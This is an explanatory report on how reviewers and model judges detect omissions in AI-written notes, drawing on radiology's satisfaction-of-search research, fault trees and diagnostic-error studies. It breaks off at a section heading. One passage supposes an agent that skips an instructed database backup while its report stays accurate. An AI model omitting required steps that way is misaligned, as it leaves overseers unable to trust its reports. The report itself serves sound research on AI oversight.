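# Detecting omissions in AI outputs and agent actions: lessons from radiology, checklists and diagnostic error

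## What an omission is and how its detection is scored

An omission is something that a piece of work should contain but does not, such as a fact missing from a summary, a test missing from a treatment plan, or a step that nobody carried out. A commission is content that the author wrongly added or altered, or an action wrongly taken. Anyone reviewing an AI system's work has to look for both. Language models now draft medical notes, write software and work through long tasks as agents, and in many of these settings a person or a second model should check the result before anyone relies on it. The usual explanation for why omissions get past review is that nothing on the page shows they are there, but the evidence that people find them harder to catch than stated errors is mixed.

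Medical researchers have worked on detecting omissions for decades. Radiologists who have found one abnormality on an image are less likely to report a second, an effect called satisfaction of search. Hospitals have run trials of checklists, and researchers have studied missed diagnoses and abnormal results that nobody followed up. Most comparable tests of AI output date from 2025 and 2026.

### Dropped facts, unstated requirements and actions not taken

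The easiest omissions to define are facts that are missing from the output but present in the source, the material a reviewer uses to judge completeness. *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) defines omission this way, as the absence of important details that a reader would expect given the input. Many examples come from AI scribes, products that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) played recordings of 14 simulated consultations to five scribes. In one recording, a pregnant patient reports an aspirin allergy, which was missing from two of the five notes.

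Sometimes the task calls for something that no source states. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked language models for recommendations on 100 cases based on real questions from primary-care doctors to specialists. Comparing a plan with the case description will not reveal that a critical test is missing, because the description never mentions the test. Wu and colleagues therefore built their own standard. For each case, three physicians rated a long menu of possible actions from 1 to 9, for a total of 4,249 actions. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counts as an omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as a commission. Actions in between are equivocal, and the scoring assigns them no harm.

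An agent can omit an action. For example, an agent told to back up a database before changing it might make the change without the backup, yet every line of its final report could be accurate. The evidence is in the log of the agent's actions. Timing matters in a way it doesn't for a document, because a step is missing only once the time to do it has passed. A step absent from the log may also have been done but not recorded.

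Some errors could be classed as either omissions or commissions. In *One note in three*, a census of errors by AI scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe a consultation in which the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note gave the dose as 500 mg up to four times a day. One auditor could call this a wrong dose and another an omission of "two tablets". Anderson and colleagues put partly correct entries in a separate class, so such cases count as neither.

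In research on automation, "omission error" has a different meaning: a mistake by the person using the system. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who apply the term when people fail to notice a problem because an automated system did not detect it. In this report, that is a failure of review. In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, for example, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the decision-support software gave no alert than when they worked without the software.

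### Why completeness needs an outside standard

In an example from Oukelmoun and colleagues, a hospital report records that a patient had a hepatectomy (the removal of part of the liver) and no infection afterwards, but the summary says only that the patient had surgery. Because the summary is true, a reviewer who checks each sentence against the report will pass it. To object, the reviewer needs the report and some idea of who will read the summary and why, and must judge whether the type of operation matters to that reader. It certainly matters to the next surgeon, but probably not to someone counting operations.

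Ehud Reiter, in *Dont ignore omissions!*, describes how this affects the evaluation of computer-generated text. To check accuracy, evaluators split a text into claims and test each one. There is less agreement on how to check for omissions. In translation, the source can serve as the list of required content, since nearly all of it should reach the reader. A summary is meant to leave things out, so someone who knows the field has to decide which content it needs to serve its purpose.

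Those decisions are unstable unless someone writes down the criteria. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two leading models grade the importance of the same clinical details. The models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.177, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Two graders working from a written rubric reached 0.662, although the pair of models and the set of details also differed.

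The extra labour may explain why researchers study omissions less than "hallucination", the common term for content that a model invents. In a quick search of the papers from ACL 2025, a large computational linguistics conference, Reiter found 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". For EMNLP 2025, a sister conference, the counts were 64 and 1. In a collection of the field's papers from early 2024, the ratio was about five to one. The real gap is probably smaller, because papers about completeness often use other words, such as "coverage" or "recall". Reiter suspects that researchers favour hallucination because they understand it better.

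### How common omissions are

In medical recommendations, omissions account for most of the serious errors. Wu and colleagues tested 31 models in the first version of their study and found potentially severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model. Omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors, but only about half of harmful errors of all grades. Part of that 76.6% comes from the rubric, since omissions also made up 63.9% of severe errors for a reference system that chose actions at random. Their 2026 revision reports potentially severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, with omissions making up over 80% of severe errors. It cautions that the automated grader was strict and often scored an action as omitted when the plan only implied it. A reference plan that recommended nothing did more potential harm than any model tested. In another benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 also scored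 higher for harm by omission than by commission, averaging 1.13 and 0.09 respectively.

The largest sentence-by-sentence count of hallucinations and omissions in consultation summaries comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), often called the CREOLA study after the annotation platform it used. Fifty doctors examined 450 notes, made by running 25 transcripts through 18 different model set-ups. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes and omissions in 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts. These percentages are not directly comparable because their denominators differ. The doctors counted 191 hallucinated sentences and 1,712 omitted ones, or roughly 0.4 and 3.8 per note. They judged 44% of the hallucinations serious, meaning that they could change a patient's diagnosis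 or treatment, against 16.7% of the omissions. Serious omissions still outnumbered serious hallucinations by 286 to 84.

These rates also depend heavily on the prompt. The notes for the 25 transcripts had 138 omissions with one prompt and 84 with a more detailed one. The total rose to 235 when the model broke each transcript into separate facts before writing the note from them.

Audits of AI scribes mostly report omissions as a share of all errors. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read scripted consultations aloud to two commercial products and then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) tested a general chatbot on transcripts and found 23.6 errors per case. One of the chatbot's notes on a pneumonia patient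 left out the recommendation to admit the patient to hospital. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compared seven scribes in the UK.

| Audit | What produced the notes | How the auditors found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Two commercial scribes | Residents reviewed notes of consultations they had just read aloud | 83% and 54% |
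| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes | Graders used a rubric of key elements | 76.3% |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | Graders used a list of key elements | 86.3% |
| Draper and colleagues | Seven scribes | Reviewers compared notes with a checked transcript | 83.8% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three commercial scribes | Models proposed errors and other model calls tried to refute them | 23.1% |

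Like the CREOLA study, Draper and colleagues found that omissions were more common than hallucinations but less often severe. Doctors rated 5.3% of omissions as severe, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations, but there were so many omissions that they still made up 60% of the severe errors.

Errors of commission sometimes outnumber omissions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with access to video as well as sound, and therefore able to record more, made 36 errors of commission and 10 of omission across 2,160 data points in simulated medication histories.

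### Why the counts disagree

The 23.1% in the last row of the table depends on how Fox and colleagues checked for errors. They ran the same 142 consultations through three products and obtained 565 notes. A model searched the notes in twelve passes, most of them aimed at one type of error, and 5,898 of the candidates it proposed passed a filter for importance. Two models were then instructed to refute each candidate if they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one. Only 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions survived, compared with 24.6% of those from the search for invented content. A reviewer can check for invented content by looking for the statement in the transcript, but confirming an omission also requires arguing that the missing fact belonged in the note. If the candidates from the search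 for omissions had also survived at a rate of 24.6%, omission would have been the largest class of error.

Fox and colleagues then measured how much the standard of review matters. They had one of the reviewing models judge 1,295 of the candidates again, changing only the instruction. The model upheld 9.3% of the candidates when told to refute them where defensible, and 79.0% when told to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

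The strictness of the review standard explains much less of the difference in the mix of errors. Across the standards that Fox and colleagues compared, omissions made up only 22.3% to 33.9% of upheld findings, compared with 54% to 86% in the other audits. Some of the remaining difference must come from how auditors search. A grader with a list of expected elements will find every one that is missing, but the list doesn't help them find invented content. The product also matters, since the two that Biro and colleagues tested differed by 29 percentage points under the same reviewers.

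Auditors must also decide where in the note a fact has to appear. Fox and colleagues re-examined 40 omission candidates that their panel had rejected, 10 of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. An auditor who requires an allergy to be in the allergy section would have counted such cases as omissions. The reported omission rate also depends on whether the denominator is errors, notes or sentences. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that doctors reported for their own AI-drafted notes in a pilot by Taylor and colleagues. Omissions seem to be common in these notes and often the most numerous kind of error, but a single figure for how common they are is hard to interpret without knowing how they were counted.

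### Scoring a reviewer

To measure how well a reviewer finds omissions, researchers need to know in advance which items are faulty, so they often plant the faults themselves. They then report the detection rate, which is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything detects every fault.

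A reviewer reads ten notes, five with an omission and five complete, and gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 10. The notes with omissions get 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2, and the complete notes get 8, 5, 3, 2 and 1. Which notes the reviewer flags depends on the decision threshold, the amount of evidence the reviewer requires before reporting a fault.

| Flag the note if its score is at least | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
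|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% |

The reviewer catches more omissions further down the table but is no better at telling the notes apart, because the scores are identical in every row. A new instruction such as "be thorough" can have this effect, so a rise in detection can't be taken as an improvement in skill until the false alarm rate is known.

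Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) measures skill independently of the threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty note gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. The example has 25 such pairs. The faulty note scores higher in 17 and ties in one, so the AUC is 17.5 out of 25, or 0.70. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and scoring every faulty note above every sound one gives 1.

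Some studies of model judges, language models prompted to review another system's output, use a more lenient measure called paired discrimination. The judge scores a faulty text and a corrected version of the same text, its twin, and the measure is how often the faulty one is rated worse, again with half credit for ties and 0.5 as chance. If the five complete notes above are the twins of the five faulty ones, in the order listed, the faulty note is rated worse in every pair (for example, 9 against 8 and 7 against 5). Paired discrimination is then 1.0, while the AUC is still 0.70. The two differ because some notes look more suspicious than others for reasons unrelated to the omission, and comparing twins removes those differences. A reviewer in ordinary use never has the twin, so Fox and colleagues treat the paired score as an upper limit on what a judge could do.

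How useful a flag is depends on how common omissions are. If 150 of 1,000 notes have an omission, which is close to the census rate, the reviewer in the example would flag 90 of them and 170 complete notes at a threshold of 6. About two in three flags would be false, and the reviewer would miss the other 60 notes with omissions.

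## Why radiologists miss a second abnormality after finding the first

In the 1960s, radiologists first described satisfaction of search, the tendency to overlook a second abnormality after finding one. The name comes from a guess that readers stop looking because the first find satisfies them. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research since then, cites an estimate that the effect accounts for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error. It occurs in X-rays of the chest, abdomen and skeleton, and in scans of patients with multiple injuries. Later research has supported the existence of the effect more than the guess about its cause.

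### Reading the same image with and without an added nodule

Radiologists may miss a second abnormality for reasons unrelated to finding the first, such as a cluttered image or a faint second abnormality. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, devised a procedure that rules these reasons out. They started with chest radiographs, some of which showed a real, or "native", abnormality. They then made a second version of each image by adding a simulated lung nodule, which never overlapped the native abnormality. They used nodules because they could simulate few other abnormalities realistically on an X-ray. Radiologists read the images with and without the nodule, reporting any abnormalities they saw and how confident they were.

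The study scored responses to the native abnormalities but not to the nodule. Each native abnormality was identical in the versions with and without the nodule, so any change in how well readers detected it had to come from the nodule.

Berbaum and colleagues used the confidence ratings to draw an ROC curve for each reader in each condition. With the nodule present, the average area under the curve fell (p = 0.025), as did a second measure of accuracy (p = 0.017). The evidence was weaker when they pooled all the readers into a single curve (p = 0.080 and p = 0.047 for the same two measures).

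### Lower accuracy or greater reluctance to report

Later experiments with the same design gave a different result. *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography* (Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues, 2013) used chest CT scans, which a reader views as a long series of slices. In the first experiment, 18 radiology trainees read 70 scans with and without added nodules. Half of the scans had subtle abnormalities of their own. For the second experiment, the researchers replaced many of the scans with ones whose abnormalities were easier to see, and recruited 14 more trainees. In both experiments, readers missed more of these native abnormalities when nodules were present but also raised fewer false alarms, because the nodules had raised their threshold for reporting an abnormality. The area under the ROC curve did not change.

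*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) found the same effect in digital chest X-rays. Twenty radiologists read 64 radiographs twice, once with and once without an added nodule. Half of the radiographs showed native abnormalities, such as pneumonia or a broken rib. Adding the nodule made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.93), but it made the radiologists more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (p < 0.001). The researchers also reanalysed their film experiments from 1990 and 2000 with newer statistics. In those experiments, accuracy had fallen, but the radiologists' threshold for reporting had also risen, which nobody had noticed at the time.

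The table gives the rates at the middle of the range of thresholds readers used. The false alarms are reports of an abnormality other than a nodule.

| Experiments | Nodule added? | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, 1990 and 2000 | No | 52.0% | 18.5% |
| Film, 1990 and 2000 | Yes | 45.4% | 15.0% |
| Digital, 2015 | No | 34.6% | 11.5% |
| Digital, 2015 | Yes | 29.0% | 7.5% |

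It is unclear why accuracy fell in the film experiments and not in the digital one, though Berbaum and colleagues suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may be responsible. In *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography* (2017), 20 radiologists read 64 chest images at or near the end of a working day. Tiredness did not bring back the earlier pattern of reduced accuracy, and according to Adamo and colleagues the effect was again mainly a reluctance to report.

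A drop in accuracy and a rise in the threshold for reporting call for different remedies. If the nodule makes the native abnormality harder to see, readers need a better look at the image, perhaps through a separate search for each kind of abnormality. Urging them to report more would increase both detections and false alarms, and they would still be less accurate than they were without the nodule. If they see the native abnormality as well as ever but want stronger evidence before they mention it, another search would add little. It would help more to have them write down doubtful findings with a confidence rating, or to tell them how serious a miss would be, although false alarms would also rise.

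An unchanged ROC curve doesn't prove that readers looked at everything. In the CT experiments, readers also spent less time on slices without abnormalities when there were nodules elsewhere in the scan. A reader who skims part of a scan will report fewer real abnormalities and fewer false positives there, which looks the same as a stricter threshold for reporting. Encouraging that reader to report more would not recover abnormalities on slices they barely examined. In the 2015 study, the nodule had no significant effect on inspection time (p = 0.58), so reluctance to report is the more likely explanation there, although total time can't show where the radiologists looked.

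### Failures to look, to recognise and to report

Eye-tracking can show where radiologists looked, and researchers use it to sort misses into three classes, which Wolfe (2024) traces to work from the 1970s. In a search error, the eyes never land on or near the target. In a recognition error, they land on it too briefly for the radiologist to recognise it. In a decision error, the radiologist looks at the target for long enough but dismisses it.

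Radiologists have usually looked at the abnormalities they miss. In a 1995 experiment by Samuel and colleagues, described by Adamo and colleagues, the radiologists' eyes had landed on about 90% of the missed abnormalities. Recognition errors rose by 20% when the image contained another abnormality.

The results are different in psychology laboratories, where volunteers often do a much simpler task, searching a screen for one or two letter Ts scattered among L-like shapes. In *What eye-tracking can tell us about multiple-target visual search* (Cain, Adamo and Mitroff, 2012), volunteers had never looked at half of the second targets they missed. Some volunteers wasted time looking again at the target they had already found. Adamo and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. Radiologists know where abnormalities tend to occur, but an abnormality can be hard to distinguish from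 normal anatomy. A T could be anywhere on the screen but is obvious once someone looks at it.

Recognition and decision errors are harder to separate from each other. Researchers usually apply a single cut-off to how long the eyes rested on the abnormality, but some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (2000), Berbaum, Franken and colleagues instead had 20 observers read 58 chest radiographs with and without a nodule and describe aloud what they were attending to. They counted a miss as a decision error if the observer talked about the right spot and then dismissed it. Fewer misses met this test than researchers had estimated from viewing times, so most seemed to be failures of recognition. Talking also reduced the satisfaction of search effect, possibly because it made the observers search more deliberately.

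Nearly all of this eye-tracking evidence from radiology dates from the film era, when adding a nodule to an image made radiologists less accurate at detecting other abnormalities. Researchers have since found that radiologists are reluctant to report further abnormalities, which the older evidence may not explain.

### How large the effect is when the order of finds counts

The nodule experiments compare images with and without a nodule, but they don't account for whether the reader found the nodule first, or at all. To study the effect of finding a target, psychologists use displays with one easy and one hard target and select the trials in which the person found the easy one first. They then compare how often people find the hard target in those trials with how often they find a hard target when it is the only target.

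This comparison exaggerates the effect. When the hard target happens to be in a conspicuous place, people often find it first, and the trial drops out of the analysis. The trials that remain are the ones in which the hard target was especially hard. In 2020, Becker and colleagues worked out how often people would find the hard target second if each find had no influence on the other. Call the hard target A and the easy one B, and let *s* be the share of trials in which A came second, out of those where the person found both. The expected rate is then

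P(A) × P(B) × *s* ÷ [P(A) × P(B) × *s* + P(B) × (1 − P(A))]

For example, suppose people find the hard target in 60% of 1,000 displays and the easy one in 90%, and finding the easy target has no effect on finding the hard one. They would find both targets in 540 displays and only the easy one in 360. Suppose also that they find the hard target second in 80% of the 540 displays, which is 432. The easy target would then be the first or only find in 792 displays, and people would find the hard target in 432 of those, or 54.5%. This rate is lower than 60% even though finding the easy target had no effect.

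The effect remains in real data after the correction. Adamo and colleagues calculated its size for one data set in several ways, using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The uncorrected comparison gave a d of 1.63. Comparing each two-target display with an identical display that lacked the easy target gave 1.50, and Becker's formula gave 0.95.

### Rival explanations

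The evidence is mostly against the oldest explanation, which is that radiologists stop searching once they find one abnormality. If they did, they should finish sooner on images with two abnormalities than on images with one, because they would probably find one of two faster than a single one. Berbaum and colleagues timed radiologists in 1991 and found no such difference. Samuel and colleagues found that radiologists spent less time on images with several abnormalities, but they allowed only 30 seconds per image, and the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of them. Among laboratory volunteers, stopping immediately after the first find accounts for only a small share of misses.

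A weaker version of this explanation has better support. According to Adamo and colleagues, people who spend less time searching after finding the first target miss more second targets, even when researchers control for differences in sustained attention. The same seems to be true of text. *Visual Search Array Structure and Satisfaction of Search Errors* (Gloskey, 2018) describes a proofreading experiment in which people who had found an easy typo searched less thoroughly afterwards and were less likely to find a hard one. It made no difference whether the words were in a line or scattered across the screen.

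How long people keep searching seems to depend partly on whether they expect to find anything else. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues tested this with untrained volunteers in *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog of Medical Image Analysis* (2023). They used photographs of natural scenes, because the dense detail resembles breast tissue on a scan, and hid zero, one or two semi-transparent faces in each. The volunteers clicked on each face they saw. They were less likely to find a faint face when the image also contained an obvious one, and the effect was larger in groups that rarely saw images with two faces. These groups may have stopped searching sooner because a second face was unlikely, or they may have needed stronger evidence before reporting one.

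Another explanation is that the first find leads people to expect more of the same kind. The most thorough test simulated baggage screening, with close to 100 possible targets. People missed fewer second targets when the two were the same colour or in the same category, such as a gun and bullets, and fewest when they were identical. But they still missed some identical ones, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. In radiology, readers were less prone to the effect when an image showed two minor fractures than when it showed a major and a minor one. This may be because they were looking for more of the same, or because the major fracture took up more of their attention.

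The remaining explanation is that the first find uses up attention or working memory. If so, removing the found target from view should help, and it does. Cain, Biggs and colleagues went further by ending the trial as soon as someone found the first target, then showing the same display without it a few trials later. People then found the remaining target as often as they found a target that had been alone from the start. People are also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reach it between about 200 and 500 milliseconds after landing on the first, which is another sign of limited attention. Distracting items close to the second target also make it easier to miss, although they don't have this effect when a target is alone.

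Adamo and colleagues point out that this explanation leaves open what uses up the attention. They propose that the first target becomes a template, a mental picture of what to look for, which occupies working memory and draws the eye to similar things until it fades. Adamo and Schmidt tested the idea with Ts and Ls in *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors* (2024). People missed the second target more often when it differed from the first in shape and rotation, and the brain response that accompanies recognising a target was weaker for those targets. But the difference appeared only in searches of a second or less. Many of the radiologists in Samuel's experiment were still reading when their 30 seconds ran out, so a template that fades this quickly could explain only some of their misses.

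No single explanation covers all the results, and several causes may operate together. The most direct evidence is that the first find occupies attention, because detection recovered in experiments that removed the found target. However, most of this evidence comes from volunteers looking at letters. The remedies tried so far have helped radiologists less when they read real images. Checklists have not removed the effect in chest radiography, and Berbaum and Caldwell found in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* that marks from detection software did not remove it either.

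Looking again may not be enough. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, 22 people saw every display twice. When a display held an easy and a hard target, they missed a target on both viewings in 17.8% of cases. With two easy targets the figure was 4.8%, about what random lapses would produce. Many of the repeated misses therefore had a lasting cause, which may be that the hard target was faint. Cain, Biggs and colleagues also showed each display twice, but for the second viewing they removed the target that people already knew about.

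Searching for one type of abnormality at a time can also help. In *Advantages and disadvantages of sequential vs. simultaneous search*, non-experts searched simulated mammograms for masses and calcifications (small calcium deposits). They made fewer satisfaction-of-search errors when they looked for one type and then the other than when they looked for both at once.

### Large findings that experts don't expect

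In the experiments so far, people missed things they were trying to find. Experts can also miss something large and obvious because they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Orenstein's *The Gorilla in the Room* describes a 2013 experiment in which Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five chest CT scans, which had an average of ten nodules each. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and 83% of the radiologists did not notice it.

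Lauren Williams, Drew and colleagues repeated the gorilla experiment with abnormalities that could plausibly appear on a scan, since radiologists have no reason to look for a gorilla. Fifty radiologists checked seven chest scans for lung cancer, according to Imaging Technology News' *Clear abnormalities missed even by experienced radiologists* (2020). The last scan also showed a large breast mass and an abnormal lymph node. Two-thirds of the radiologists missed the mass and a third missed the lymph node. When the researchers asked radiologists to report a broader range of abnormalities on the same scan, 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph node.

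The instruction mattered much more than the radiologist's skill or effort. Experienced radiologists were as likely as trainees to miss the unexpected abnormalities. Eye-tracking showed no relationship between how thoroughly radiologists searched and whether they noticed these abnormalities. Radiologists who found more of the nodules were no more or less likely to see the mass and the lymph node, so there is no sign that finding nodules distracted them. Williams suggests that radiologists could assess the whole scan before searching for anything specific.

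### What carries over to reviewing AI output

A lesion that a radiologist misses is still visible in the image but absent from the report, so a second radiologist who read only the report would not know about it. Similarly, a fact missing from an AI system's summary is still in the transcript or the patient's record, and a reviewer has to look there to find it.

The three kinds of failure have rough counterparts in reviewing AI summaries. A reviewer may never open the transcript, read the relevant line without realising that the summary lacks it, or notice the gap and decide it isn't worth mentioning. As in radiology, these failures need different remedies. A log of which documents the reviewer opened would reveal only the first.

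The comparison doesn't hold when the missing item isn't in the source either, as with a test that a treatment plan should have included, because the reviewer has no equivalent of the image to recheck. The experiments on inattentional blindness may be more relevant in these cases, because what radiologists noticed depended on what they had been asked to find. A reviewer whose instructions mention only invented content might similarly overlook missing content, but that is an extrapolation from images to text.

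No published experiment appears to have tested whether finding one error in an AI system's output makes a reviewer more likely to miss the next. This matters because errors tend to occur together. In Fox and colleagues' census of AI scribes, notes with at least one confirmed error averaged about three and a half. Their benchmark for model judges can't be used to test this effect because each faulty note contains only one planted error.

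Studies of code review are more relevant, though only partly. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review a code change that contained several bugs. Some could see an earlier reviewer's comment on one of the bugs. The researchers expected the comment to distract developers from bugs of other types, but it did not. When it concerned a type of bug that developers don't usually check for, it made them more likely to find another of the same type. This is reassuring for teams that share their comments, but the developers read about the first bug instead of finding it themselves, so the experiment doesn't rule out satisfaction of search. *First Come First Served* (2022) also planted two defects in one code change, but it studied the position of files in the review.

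*Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested how well language models find known errors in documents, code and scripts. When a model reviewed the work twice in the same session, it caught 16% of contextual errors, compared with 13% for a review in a separate session. For another type of error, however, the repeated review had the lowest detection rate of any method tested. The researchers suggest that a second pass may shift a model's attention from some errors to others without finding more overall, but this is only a hypothesis because they did not track individual errors from one pass to the next.

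The nodule design would be easy to adapt to AI-written notes. Researchers could take a set of notes, half of them complete and half missing one fact from the transcript, and make a second version of each with an obvious invented statement elsewhere. Reviewers would read both versions with the transcript and rate their confidence that something was missing. Only their responses about the missing fact would count. If the invented statement lowered the AUC, reviewers would need a better way of searching. If the AUC stayed the same while detections and false alarms both fell, researchers would have to check whether reviewers had become reluctant to report omissions or stopped reading the transcript as closely.

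## How well people notice missing content

In two studies that planted omissions and visible errors in medical text, doctors caught both about equally often. Model judges, by contrast, are much worse at finding omissions. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, takes the usual view that omissions may be especially hard to find because a reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Laboratory experiments on learning, visual search and judgement support this view, though the two studies of doctors do not.

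### Learning and searching when the cue is absent

In the late 1960s, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons to peck a lit disc for food. On some trials the disc had a black dot. One group got food only when the dot was there, and another only when it was missing. The dot was equally informative for both groups, but the first group learned the task much better. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect.

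Newman, Wolff and Hearst (1980) found the same effect in college students. In *Identity Relation Can Serve as the Distinguishing Feature*, McCann, Dykeman and colleagues (1986) gave adults cards with letters on them. The cards differed in whether the letters on one side matched. People solved the task in significantly fewer trials when a match marked the correct card than when it marked the wrong one.

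*Concepts*, a classroom demonstration from Tufts University, illustrates how much harder it can be to notice that something is absent than that it is present. Students choose between two groups of numbers, A and B, and learn immediately whether they were right. If the correct group is always the one with a 4 in it, the vast majority work out the rule within ten trials. If the correct group is always the one without a 4, a student will almost certainly not work it out within 20.

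The effect doesn't always appear. One researcher failed twice to reproduce it in young children, using materials and procedures similar to those of earlier experiments. The experiments also use learning tasks, in which people start out not knowing which feature matters. A doctor checking a clinical note already knows that allergies matter and only has to notice that one is missing.

An experiment with a dinner place setting is closer to what a reviewer does. Adults saw two versions of the setting, one with 15 items and one with 9, and tried to identify the six items added or removed. They identified significantly more of the added items. However, they could see the added items but had to remember the missing ones, and a reviewer with the transcript open relies less on memory.

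A similar asymmetry appears in visual search, which requires no learning and little memory. In 1985, Treisman and Souther asked people to find the odd shape in a display. When the target was a circle with a line through it among plain circles, adding more plain circles did not slow people down. When the target was a plain circle among circles with lines, search time rose steadily with the number of circles. Treisman's explanation is that people detect a line anywhere on the display at once, but have to inspect the circles one by one to find where a line is missing. They did eventually find the plain circle, so in this experiment the missing line affected their speed more than their accuracy.

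### Fault trees with branches removed

The best-known evidence that people overlook gaps in a document comes from Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault trees* (1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Theirs sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

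People who saw the whole tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The first group had given those three branches 39.0%, so the second group should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14.0% there. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and put 22.7% under "all other problems" when they should have put 61.1%.

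People reassigned most of the missing branches' share to the branches they could still see. For example, the estimate for the battery rose from 26% to 43% when three other branches were removed. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that people were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out. Asking participants to consider how complete the tree was helped only partly, and experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. People also judged a branch to be more important when it was split into two, although it covered the same problems.

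There are at least three possible reasons for this, and Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate them in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People may judge by the causes that come to mind, and the tree prompts only some of them. They may be unsure where a cause belongs, and file a problem from a missing branch under one that remains. They may also assume that an expert's diagram covers everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied the credibility of the tree's supposed source, and had people list causes and sort them into categories. They found broad support for the first explanation, and found that uncertainty about categories sometimes made the problem worse.

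That second result weakens the original finding a little. Someone who files a faulty ignition switch under "battery" has still thought of the ignition switch, so part of the shortfall may come from the labels rather than from overlooking anything. But the gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it.

The fault tree result is the most worrying laboratory finding for people who review AI output. A treatment plan organized under neat headings resembles a fault tree, and a reviewer who works through the headings may never think of one that is missing. But reviewers have to find specific missing items, and Fischhoff and colleagues measured people's probability estimates, not how often they found such items.

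### Diagnoses that nobody considered

A doctor can miss a diagnosis by never considering it. One cause is premature closure, in which the doctor settles on a first diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives. In 2005, Graber and colleagues examined 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, using medical records and, where possible, interviews with the doctors. Ninety of the errors injured patients, 33 of whom died. Faulty thinking contributed to 74% of the cases, and premature closure was the most common single cause. Lack of knowledge was rarely the problem, so most of these doctors probably knew of the correct diagnosis but did not think of it or gave it up too early.

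Singh and colleagues (2013) reviewed the charts of primary-care patients and found 190 diagnostic errors. The missed conditions were mostly common ones, such as pneumonia, heart failure and cancer. In 81.1% of cases, the doctor had not recorded a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. Problems with ordering tests contributed to 57.4% of the errors, problems with taking the patient's history to 56.3%, problems with the physical examination to 47.4%, and problems with following up or tracking results to 14.7%.

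Both studies show that serious omissions occur in diagnosis, but neither can show that omissions are harder to notice than other errors. The researchers started from cases that had gone wrong, so they had no correct diagnoses for comparison. If doctors also leave out the differential in 80% of the cases they get right, its absence explains little about why the other cases went wrong. A doctor may also consider a condition without writing it down. Hindsight can bias judgements about premature closure, because a discarded alternative looks more reasonable once people know it was correct.

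A missed diagnosis also tends to come with a wrong one. If a doctor records a stomach bug in a child who has a dangerous complication of diabetes, the chart contains both a wrong diagnosis and an omission. A reviewer could catch the error by noticing that a stomach bug doesn't fit the symptoms, without first thinking of diabetes.

### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

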